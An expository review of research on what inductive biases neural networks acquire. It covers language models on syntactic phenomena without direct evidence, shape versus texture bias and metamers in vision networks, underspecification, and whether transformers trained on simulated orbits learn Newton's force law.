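Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers beat chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words without direct evidence. This challenges the claim that speech is too poor to learn from, but only weakly for question formation, where the transformer's score is barely above chance and doesn't improve with more text. The 5-gram model did better, although it can't connect an auxiliary at the front with a gap many words later, so some of the answers must be predictable from local word sequences. The transformer did better on the standard type, with clauses like "who did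 read the book", scoring 58.9 per cent at 50 million words against 48.4 for the 5-gram model.

The averages for islands and binding are misleading in a similar way. At 50 million words, the transformer got 91.3 per cent of one type of island right and 41.6 per cent of another. It scored 79.9 per cent on a type of binding that includes "The boy said the girl likes herself", where the nearest noun is the right one. It scored 50.3 per cent on a type that includes "The girl said that the man who likes the woman hurt himself", where the nearest noun is wrong. It may simply have learned to match the reflexive to the nearest noun.

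Restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect. For question formation, the transformer's score at 50 million words rose from 53.8 to 54.1 per cent. The network hardly learned the rule either way, so this result doesn't show that direct evidence is unnecessary. LSTMs did worse, at 45.8 per cent without the evidence and 48.2 with it.

### Are children better learners?

For comparison, Yang and colleagues collected scores from earlier studies of children. On binding, children's scores rose from 57.5 per cent at about four to 89.4 per cent at six, while the transformer reached 73.1 per cent after 100 million words. On the type of island that the transformer scored lowest on, children improved from 55.3 per cent at age three to four to 92.5 per cent a year later. The researchers conclude that children learn most of these phenomena from less input.

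They also warn that the numbers aren't directly comparable, because the children had to produce sentences or act out their meaning, whereas the networks chose between two sentences. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the networks' test and almost nothing on the children's, so younger children's 38 per cent on question formation isn't worse than the transformer's 55.7 per cent. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* similarly argues that earlier networks without language-specific biases had much more data than children and easier tasks. There is therefore good evidence that children do better, but nobody can yet say by how much.

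### Adding a bias

If children need a bias, researchers can try giving one to a network. Yang and colleagues tried three biases in a small transformer trained on 10 million words. In one case, they first trained the network on strings of matching brackets, which might prepare it for nested phrases. In another, a parsing program marked which words in each sentence depended on which, and training pushed the network to attend to words close together in that structure.

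The third version imitated a young child's limited memory by making distant words harder to use. A transformer gives each earlier word a score that determines how much it influences the next prediction. The researchers changed this to

score = usual score − 0.6^*t* × distance,

where *t* counts passes through the training text. At *t* = 1, a word five places back loses 3 points, which cuts its influence relative to the current word to a twentieth of normal (e^−3). By *t* = 10 it loses only 0.03 points.

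The network trained with sentence structures did best on broad tests of grammar, followed by the one with limited memory. The gains on POSH-BENCH were smaller and less consistent. Sentence structures helped with question formation and binding, while brackets combined with limited memory helped with islands. Even a fairly explicit hierarchical bias did not make the network learn as efficiently as a child, though other ways of building in that bias might work better.

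In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to train a bias into a network before it saw any English. They started from a Bayesian prior, which assigns each possible rule a probability before any data arrive. Each rule defined an artificial language, such as the one containing AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior had a simplicity bias, favouring languages with short definitions.

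They transferred this bias to an LSTM by repeating a procedure 25,000 times. Each time, they drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's weights, which every new copy starts with, so that a new copy would learn the language better.

On 56 new artificial languages, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic Bayesian model to do equally well, while the specially trained network nearly matched the Bayesian model. On 8.5 million words of speech to children, the special training lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words. The benefit was larger with less data. For a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, perplexity fell from 57.4 to 51.2. The bias from the special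 training also helped with recursion, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resembles the repeated patterns in the artificial languages.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, deny that the network acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout, but this network only begins from a good starting point and then reduces its errors on the examples. When they trained it for 55 passes through the data instead of 6 to 15, it got worse at predicting new strings. They also tested a language whose strings are a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with at most 16 of each letter, the network scored perfectly on the original measure, which uses only the 25 most common strings. But it couldn't predict where a string should end once there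 were more than 38 of each letter, whereas the Bayesian model had found the exact rule.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, suggest that such training gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters. They found that training on one well-chosen artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000. Whatever the mechanism is, McCoy and Griffiths's result shows that experience with other material can give a network a useful bias for language, but not that children have the same bias.

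### These two fluffy dogs

Networks have done better with another preference that people show without direct evidence. In experiments with invented languages, people first learn phrases with a noun and one modifier, such as "dogs two" or "dogs fluffy". They then combine several modifiers without having been shown what order to use. They tend to put the adjective closest to the noun, then the number, then a word like "these", as in English "these two fluffy dogs". In some of these experiments, the preference appeared even in people whose native language orders modifiers differently.

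Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, ran a similar test on transformers. They edited 100 million tokens of Wikipedia so that no noun had more than one such modifier, then compared the probabilities that networks trained on this text gave to phrases such as "two fluffy dogs" and "fluffy two dogs". Networks of 52, 110 and 350 million parameters gave the human-like order a higher probability in 76, 73 and 70 per cent of 150 pairs, so more parameters didn't strengthen the preference.

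The networks' preference differed from people's in one respect. It was strongest for words like "these" together with numbers, while people's is usually strongest for words like "these" together with adjectives. One explanation for the human preference is that people put words closer together if they often occur together, and adjectives have the closest association with nouns. Adjectives also had the closest association with nouns in the networks' training text, but the strength of the association didn't predict which orders the networks preferred.

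The text still contained other clues, because the filter covered only demonstratives, numbers and adjectives. Phrases such as "the two dogs" presumably remained, and a network could have learned that "these" behaves like "the". That wouldn't explain why the preference was weakest for "these" with adjectives. So the experiment shows that a general-purpose learner can learn this preference from indirect evidence in adult writing, but it doesn't show that people learn it the same way.

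### Which steps of the argument survive?

Children do face rival rules, and the word-specific rules that Yedetore and colleagues' networks learned make the choice harder than the textbook example suggests. The claim that the input doesn't rule out the wrong rules has weakened, because networks learned something about islands and word order without direct evidence. The result for islands depends on the test, however. Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two types of island under stricter conditions. The claim still holds for question formation when the input is text, because none of these networks learned the rule from a child-sized amount.

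But children receive more than text. In 2024 Aditya Yedetore and Najoung Kim found that transformers were more likely to learn hierarchical rules if their training included the meanings of sentences. Such help doesn't depend on sight, since blind children also know a good deal about what people mean.

The results count most against the idea that a general-purpose learner couldn't find the correct rules at all. GPT-2, a transformer without built-in grammar, scored 78.7 per cent on question formation after training on 40 gigabytes of text. At six bytes a word, that is about 6.7 billion words, more than 100 times the upper estimate of what a child has heard by age five. Children must therefore have better biases or better evidence than these networks, but the experiments don't show that the biases must be specific to language.

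## Do networks trained on photographs learn the invariances people have?

Researchers compare rival rules of grammar using sentences on which the rules disagree, but ordinary speech contains few of them. With photographs, researchers can create such cases themselves. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and convolutional networks pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and recorded which animal each reported. The mixed animals in the example of the cats and elephants come from this experiment.

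### A cat in elephant skin

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as animal fur or a crowd of bottles. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, which included cat, elephant, car and bottle. The researchers combined the two sets using style transfer, which keeps the larger contours of one picture but gives it the fine-grained patterns of another. They made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total (16 × 16 × 5). Their analysis left out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture belonged to the same category.

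Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise that limited further processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. All four had correctly classified every original object and texture, so they could have answered with either the object or the texture.

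When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. Among the networks, AlexNet chose it 42.9 per cent of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent. These figures exclude a substantial number of answers, from both people and networks, that matched neither. Another ten people were told to ignore shape and pick the texture, but still showed a substantial preference for shape.

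A network that examined ImageNet photographs only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct category, out of 1,000, among its first five guesses for 70.0 per cent of them, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network can therefore do fairly well using local texture alone, and most training pictures do little to stop it from relying on texture.

Geirhos and colleagues then redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The small-patch network scored only 10.0 per cent on these pictures, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them scored 79.0 per cent, and in the cue-conflict test it chose shape 81 per cent of the time, up from 22. It also scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, where it had an advantage because its weights came from earlier training on ImageNet.

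The researchers conclude that the preference for texture came from the training data, not the network's design. But in ordinary photographs, texture and shape usually both indicate the correct label, so something in the network or its training must have favoured texture. Training on the restyled photographs overrode this inductive bias because texture no longer helped to identify the object.

### Removing one cue at a time

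Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds. The textures, such as a crowd of bottles, also carried colour and small shapes. Style transfer spread the texture over the background too, so it filled the whole picture while the shape took up only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were outlines of objects, which could have steered them towards shape.

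Geirhos and colleagues had partly tested the second objection themselves. In a control experiment, they cut the textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, which suggests that the textured backgrounds had exaggerated it. However, the researchers found these pictures harder to interpret because shape and texture were less distinct.

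Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time, using 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. Nine squares broke up the overall outline, and 36 also broke up the parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds, then clicked on a written category name. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

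| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned pictures | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy from shuffling 36 squares than from smoothing, but the shuffling was also the more severe alteration. By the researchers' own measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape in a photograph, while this kind of smoothing left about half of the texture. Shuffling also adds false edges. And the network still lost 20.5 per cent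 of its accuracy from smoothing, compared with 2.1 per cent for people.

The two experiments also measure different things, namely which cue wins a conflict and which cue the network needs. Suppose elephant skin adds three points to a network's score for "elephant", and a cat's outline adds two to its score for "cat". The network will classify every cat in elephant skin as an elephant, so it never classifies by shape in the cue-conflict test. If a filter removes the fur from an ordinary cat, the two points for the outline are still enough to identify it, so the network loses no accuracy in the filter test.

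Both sets of results fit the view that a conventionally trained convolutional network relies much more than people do on small-scale patterns, whether these are called texture or local shape. This reliance can vary with training, even when the design stays the same. A modern training procedure more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when the 36 squares of an image were shuffled.

### Invariances that come from the photographs

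Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image. It depended more on colour when trained on medical images, and more on texture when trained on pictures of land taken from above, so the training data evidently influence which cues a network uses. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) compared this influence with the effects of the network's design and of data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures).

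They measured invariance by altering a picture and checking how far the network's internal numbers moved. If *d* is the distance between the numbers for a picture and for its altered copy, and *b* is the distance for two pictures picked at random, then

invariance = (*b* − *d*) / *b*.

A score of 1 means the alteration makes no difference to the network, and a score of 0 means it makes as much difference as swapping the picture for another. If *b* is 0.5 and shifting a picture sideways gives a *d* of 0.1, the network's invariance to that shift is 0.8.

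Bouchacourt and colleagues applied this measure to ResNet18, a convolutional network, and to a vision transformer, before and after training on ImageNet. The transformer scored slightly higher on shifted pictures, even before training, although a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position. Convolution makes the internal pattern shift along with the picture rather than stay the same. Random shifts during training raised ResNet18's accuracy from 63.5 to 69.1 per cent, so its design alone had not removed the effect of shifts.

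Training made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance, such as brightness, but less invariant to rotation and slanting. Augmentation made them only slightly more invariant to shifts and had no clear effect on most of the other invariances.

The researchers then estimated what varies within ImageNet's categories by testing how well each alteration makes one picture resemble another with the same label. Changes in appearance accounted for most of the variation, and the important changes differed between categories. Training had made the networks more invariant to changes that occur in the photographs and less invariant to changes that seem not to. Few photographs show a bus upside down, for example, so invariance to rotation would do little to help a network classify them.

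This is good evidence that a network's design matters less than one might expect. The evidence about the data is less direct, because Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and did not change how the photographs varied. Restyling ImageNet did change how they varied, at least in texture, and the network's preference changed with it.

### Pictures that only one network recognises

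Photographs can teach a network to ignore differences that occur in photographs. But most possible pictures look nothing like a photograph, and the training data provide little information about how a network should treat them. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explored these pictures in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using a method that doesn't require choosing the cues in advance. They made the network equivalent of metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same response, such as Helmholtz's two whites.

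The researchers chose a photograph and one stage of a network, and recorded the numbers the photograph produced at that stage. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels in small steps to bring the numbers it produced closer to the recorded ones. The network's weights stayed fixed.

Suppose a stage of a network only adds the brightness of two pixels. A photograph with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a total of 1.0, and noise with values of 0.3 and 0.5 gives 0.8. Raising both noise pixels by 0.1 makes them 0.4 and 0.6, which also total 1.0. The stage then gives the same output for both pictures, although the left pixel is brighter in one and the right pixel in the other. In real networks, many more different pictures can produce the same output. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, but the last stage of ResNet-50 before classification has only 2,048.

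Each stage of the network receives only the previous stage's output, so two pictures that match at one stage also match at every later stage, including the final classification. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph far better than random pairs of pictures match, and if the network classified both the same way.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from the networks' early stages, which closely resemble the original photographs. They did little better than chance on metamers made from the last stages of ten standard networks, and many of these pictures looked like noise. Three of the ten networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a test of how well networks predict brain responses. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave a similar result. Many of their late-stage metamers sounded like noise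 to people, although the networks still identified the words.

Self-supervised networks did no better at the last stages, so labels are not the cause. Training on restyled photographs gives networks a more human-like preference for shape, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise. A network can therefore acquire that preference without the other invariances of human vision. Adversarial training uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network. People recognised metamers from networks trained this way much more often, though still less often than ordinary photographs.

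The researchers also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Those networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, and metamers that were hard for people tended to be hard for other networks too. Many of the invariances are therefore specific to one network. This would be expected if training does not determine how networks treat unusual pictures, so that each treats them differently. Individual people might also have their own invariances, but nobody can synthesise human metamers this way, because the method needs the responses inside the system. Feather and colleagues doubt that invariances specific to one system are unavoidable, since adversarial training removed some of them from the networks.

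Metamers may also be unrepresentative of what a network ignores, because the search does not sample all matching pictures evenly. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-stage metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, but reports that metamers made to match several networks at once can look natural. The networks may therefore share some invariances with people and also have others that people lack. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different search that found pictures farther from the original than metamers. For the late stages of standard networks, other networks recognised these pictures much better than they recognised metamers. So an unrecognisable metamer shows that a network ignores some differences that people notice, but not that most of its invariances differ from people's.

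### Fifty networks from one recipe

Training does not always determine which rule a network learns, even for pictures that people still recognise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.

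The table gives the average accuracy of the 50 networks on several tests and the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varied between networks. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Strongly brightened | 60.7 | 0.3 |
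| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

If the 50 networks' scores follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of them fall between 75.7 and 76.1 per cent on ordinary photographs, but between 14.9 and 24.5 per cent on pixelated ones. The scores on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which networks would cope best with the distortions.

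Average accuracy can also hide differences between networks. On ObjectNet the averages hardly varied, yet any two networks gave different answers for 50.9 per cent of the pictures, compared with 24.5 per cent for ImageNet photographs of the same categories. Some of this increase is to be expected, because networks that are often wrong can give many different wrong answers.

The seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation reduced average accuracy by 56 points, much more than the networks differed from one another, so the main cause must be something all 50 shared, such as their data, design or training method. But D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed reveals only some of the networks that could fit the data equally well.

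They found a similar problem in a medical application. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in how the last phase of their training began. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera, but the difference in variation was still statistically significant after allowing for the smaller sample. Thirty copies of a larger image network, first trained on about 300 million pictures, were much more accurate than the ResNet-50 copies on every test in the table, but their accuracy on pictures with changed contrast varied more than that of the ResNet-50 copies.

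### Errors on distorted and ambiguous pictures

Researchers can compare mistakes between people and networks as well as between copies of a network. If a person and a network are each right about 80 per cent of a set of pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right about 64 per cent and both wrong about 4 per cent. They will therefore be right or wrong together on 68 per cent of the pictures by chance. Error consistency measures how far they exceed this:

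error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they are both right or both wrong on 84 per cent of the pictures, the result is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.5. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, applied this measure to an existing set of distorted pictures. They first graded 65 distortion settings by how much each lowered people's accuracy, because a given amount of blur and a given loss of contrast may not be equally hard. At the hardest settings people were only guessing, so results there provide little evidence of how people recognise objects.

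On the remaining distortions, networks trained on pictures together with text made the most consistently human-like errors, which fits CLIP's results when Burgert and colleagues removed cues. But no network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another. On milder distortions, several networks came close to that level on a second measure, which counts how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether convolutional networks or vision transformers are more human-like under both mild and severe distortions, so its ranking of these two designs is unclear.

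In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used pictures that, unlike distorted ones, have no correct answer. They were inspired by a famous drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. They mixed an image generator's numerical representations of the phrases "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70 per cent rabbit. They also used six settings for how closely the generator followed the mixture, and made ten pictures for each combination, 300 in total.

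People chose between "duck" and "rabbit" for pictures that mixed the two animals, and eight networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures. For each, the researchers estimated a switching point, the mixture at which half the answers would be "rabbit". People's switching point was close to an even mixture, while the networks generally switched to "rabbit" when the picture still contained more duck. Most networks also switched more abruptly than people did. Mixtures of an elephant and a rabbit gave similar results, though the networks' switching points were closer to an even mixture. AlexNet, the oldest network, differed from this pattern in several respects.

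People and networks drew the boundary between duck and rabbit in different places on the same pictures. The networks switched earlier, but this was not necessarily a mistake, because an even mixture of the two phrases need not produce a picture that is half duck and half rabbit. People's more gradual switch may partly reflect fatigue or inconsistent answers. Convolutional networks, vision transformers and a network modelled on the brain's visual system behaved much alike, which suggests that their design was not the main reason for the different boundaries. All eight networks had learned from ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from that training or from testing them on artificial pictures unlike ImageNet's photographs.

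## Does learning to predict motion reveal the law behind it?

Unlike a photograph, a record of motion can show a law, an invariant that holds while positions and speeds change. But people can predict motion well without knowing the law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse around the sun, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Researchers have trained neural networks on simulated orbits to test whether networks that predict the orbits well also learn the force.

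### Two ways to continue an orbit

Kepler's way of predicting a planet's next position is to fit an ellipse to its past positions. With the sun at one focus, the ellipse is

*r* = *a*(1 − *e*²) / (1 + *e* cos(θ − θ₀)),

where *r* is the planet's distance from the sun when it lies in direction θ. The past positions fix the other three numbers: *a* is half the ellipse's length, *e* measures how elongated it is (0 for a circle), and θ₀ is the direction of the point closest to the sun. Kepler also found that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The next position is therefore the point on the ellipse that makes the next area equal to the last one.

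Newton's way needs only the last two positions. Without any force, the planet would repeat its last step exactly. The sun's pull bends the path, so that

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (*GM* × Δ*t*² / *r*³) × current position.

Each position is a pair of coordinates with the sun at (0, 0), Δ*t* is the time between positions, and *GM* is the sun's mass multiplied by the gravitational constant.

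Suppose *GM* is 1, Δ*t* is 0.2 and the planet circles the sun at a distance of 1. One step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199), and it is now at (1, 0). With Kepler's method, the ellipse is a circle and the planet moves 0.2 radians per step, which takes it to (0.980, 0.199). Newton's formula gives the same point, with 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980 for the first coordinate and 0.199 for the second.

The two methods agree on every undisturbed orbit, apart from small errors that shrink with the time step, because Newton's force produces Kepler's ellipses. More undisturbed orbits would never show which method a learner has found, but a disturbance would. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, the ellipse would still predict (0.980, 0.199), but the force calculation with the new mass would give (1.000, 0.199), and the planet would eventually escape. The methods also use different invariants. Kepler's relies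 on the fixed size, shape and direction of one planet's orbit, while Newton's relies on a relation between distance and pull that is the same across all orbits.

### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The network received their positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions (R² above 0.9999). Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

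The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. For our solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses. The program found a different formula for each of five samples. In one formula the force varied with cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and in another with sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

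To check that the search could find Newton's law, the researchers also applied it to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered the law from all five samples. But the five strange formulas all describe the predictions of one network, so they are better evidence that no simple law fits those predictions than that the network learned five different laws.

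The force test also requires information that the orbits barely contain. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, because doubling the mass doubles both the pull and the planet's resistance to it. No learner could work out the strength of the force from such a path alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true forces from each test system, so it only had to account for the change in distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose distances from their common centre reveal the ratio of the masses. The formula search still returned a nonsensical law, in which the force was proportional to *m*₁ and fell exponentially with distance.

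Three language models from 2025 mostly did badly on a smaller version of the test. They received a planet's positions and ten of the forces, without being told that these numbers were forces. The training text of such models contains Newton's law many times, so a model can evidently have the formula available and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on a solar system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, of whether a network generalises according to the state. The probe trains many copies of the network, each on a small invented task whose answers depend only on the state, and compares the copies' outputs on new inputs.

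A simple case is a walker on a line with five positions. The network reads moves such as R (right) and L (left), and the state is the walker's position. Starting from position 1, both R and RRL end at position 2. For each invented task, the researchers gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 examples. If the network generalises by position, each copy should give R and RRL the same label, whichever label that is. The two measures are

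- R-IB (respecting state) = the share of pairs in the same state that receive the same answer
- D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 − the share of pairs in different states that receive the same answer

A network that outputs 0 for every input has a perfect R-IB but fails on D-IB, so the probe needs both measures. Because two different positions have the same random label half the time, even a perfect learner would have a raw D-IB of only about 0.5. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network.

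They applied the probe to orbits, using 100 small data sets with numerical answers. The copies often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state. They also applied it to the walker and to Othello, a two-player board game played on 64 squares. The Othello networks received only lists of moves, not the board itself. In the table, "trained" networks learned to predict moves before learning the invented tasks, while "untrained" networks learned only the invented tasks.

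| | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The trained networks almost never predicted an illegal move in either setting. For the walker, training usually brought the networks closer to generalising by position, though this bias weakened as the line grew from two positions to five. In Othello, training left the transformer's R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, so it treated different boards as more alike.

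Legal moves explain part of this. Two different boards can allow the same next moves and so require the same prediction. The trained transformer was more likely to treat such boards as the same. Its D-IB was 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers trained another network to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

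Boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later, so the games contain evidence that distinguishes them. But a transformer can reread the whole list of moves each time, so it may never need a single summary of the board that serves every purpose. The probe also doesn't show that the transformer lacks information about the board. Earlier training on the game raised its accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent on a new task, saying which colour had more pieces. The transformer had learned a good deal about the board but did not use the board as the basis for generalising from 100 examples.

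### Kepler with a long memory, Newton with a short one

Earlier researchers had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits using a network with his laws of motion built in. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether weaker built-in preferences would be enough, and made three changes to the transformer's task.

The first concerns space. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of 768 numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than distant ones, so the network had to learn from the orbits which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the direction in these lists that best followed the true coordinate had an R² of about 0.86. In the network's representation, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. Without a good representation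 of space, a network can hardly calculate the distance on which the force depends.

To find out what would improve the map, they trained small transformers on waves in one dimension, varying the number of training tokens (*D*) and bins (*V*). The shortfall from a perfect map followed the law

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^−1.15 × *V*^1.33.

With 1,000 bins and 10,000 tokens, this law gives a shortfall of 0.13. Using ten times as much data reduces it to 0.009, and using a tenth as many bins with the original amount of data reduces it to 0.006. Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the shortfall the same. Adding dimensions (the numbers that represent each bin) improved the map only up to about eight. With 7,000 bins, going from 32 to 768 dimensions brought little benefit and may have made the map worse. More data also helped much less once there was enough to cover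 the bins. The law comes from waves, so its exact numbers may not apply to orbits.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates, so that nearby positions had nearby values. But this change caused errors to build up when the network predicted many steps ahead, because it had to use its own slightly wrong predictions as input. Eventually, the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to handle imperfect input. With a well-chosen amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted better than those that used bins at every amount of data tested.

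These two changes improved the predictions, but the network still did not learn Newton's force. The third change was to shorten the context, the number of past positions that the network can use. The researchers then tested which quantities a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers could reproduce. With a context of 100 positions, such sums reproduced the dimensions and direction of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of two positions, they reproduced the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). As the context grew between these lengths, what the network encoded shifted gradually from Newton's force to Kepler's ellipse.

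Either network could in principle have calculated the force or the ellipse. All the simulated planets circled a sun of the same mass, so the force depended only on the current position, and two positions give a good estimate of the whole ellipse. Context length therefore acted as an inductive bias, changing which of the two adequate descriptions a network was likely to form.

The long context also predicted better, so a researcher who picked the network with the smallest prediction error would have picked the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues attribute the better prediction to noise, which harms a calculation based on two positions more than a curve fitted to a hundred, because many noisy points still outline an ellipse. At the noise level that worked best in their training, the difference between two successive positions is off by about 0.14 in each coordinate, though a planet at a distance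 of 1 moves only 0.2 between them.

This result qualifies the earlier failure but doesn't fully reverse it. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. In the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, the mass of the star varied, and two positions cannot reveal it. The new evidence also shows only that a simple calculation can extract the force from the network, not that the network uses it to make predictions. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's force would cope better with motion unlike any in its training data. A disturbed orbit, such as one around a sun that loses mass, would test this directly.

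### Balls that keep their colour

Video generators are networks that produce video from a picture, a description or the start of another video. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes large generators as treating the entire history of frames as the state of the world, where control engineers would use a few variables such as position and speed. That resembles the long context that led to Kepler's ellipses. Shortening the history isn't an easy remedy for video because recent frames often leave out part of the state. For example, only earlier frames show a ball that is now behind a screen, which is why the Zero-shot World Model lacks object permanence.

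In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls and other simple shapes that obeyed the laws of classical mechanics. Larger generators and more data improved predictions for the kinds of motion in the training videos, and also for tests that combined features the generators had seen only separately, such as a familiar size with a familiar speed. But the generators still predicted motion poorly outside the range they had trained on, such as at unfamiliar speeds, where a learner that knew the law would have had no difficulty.

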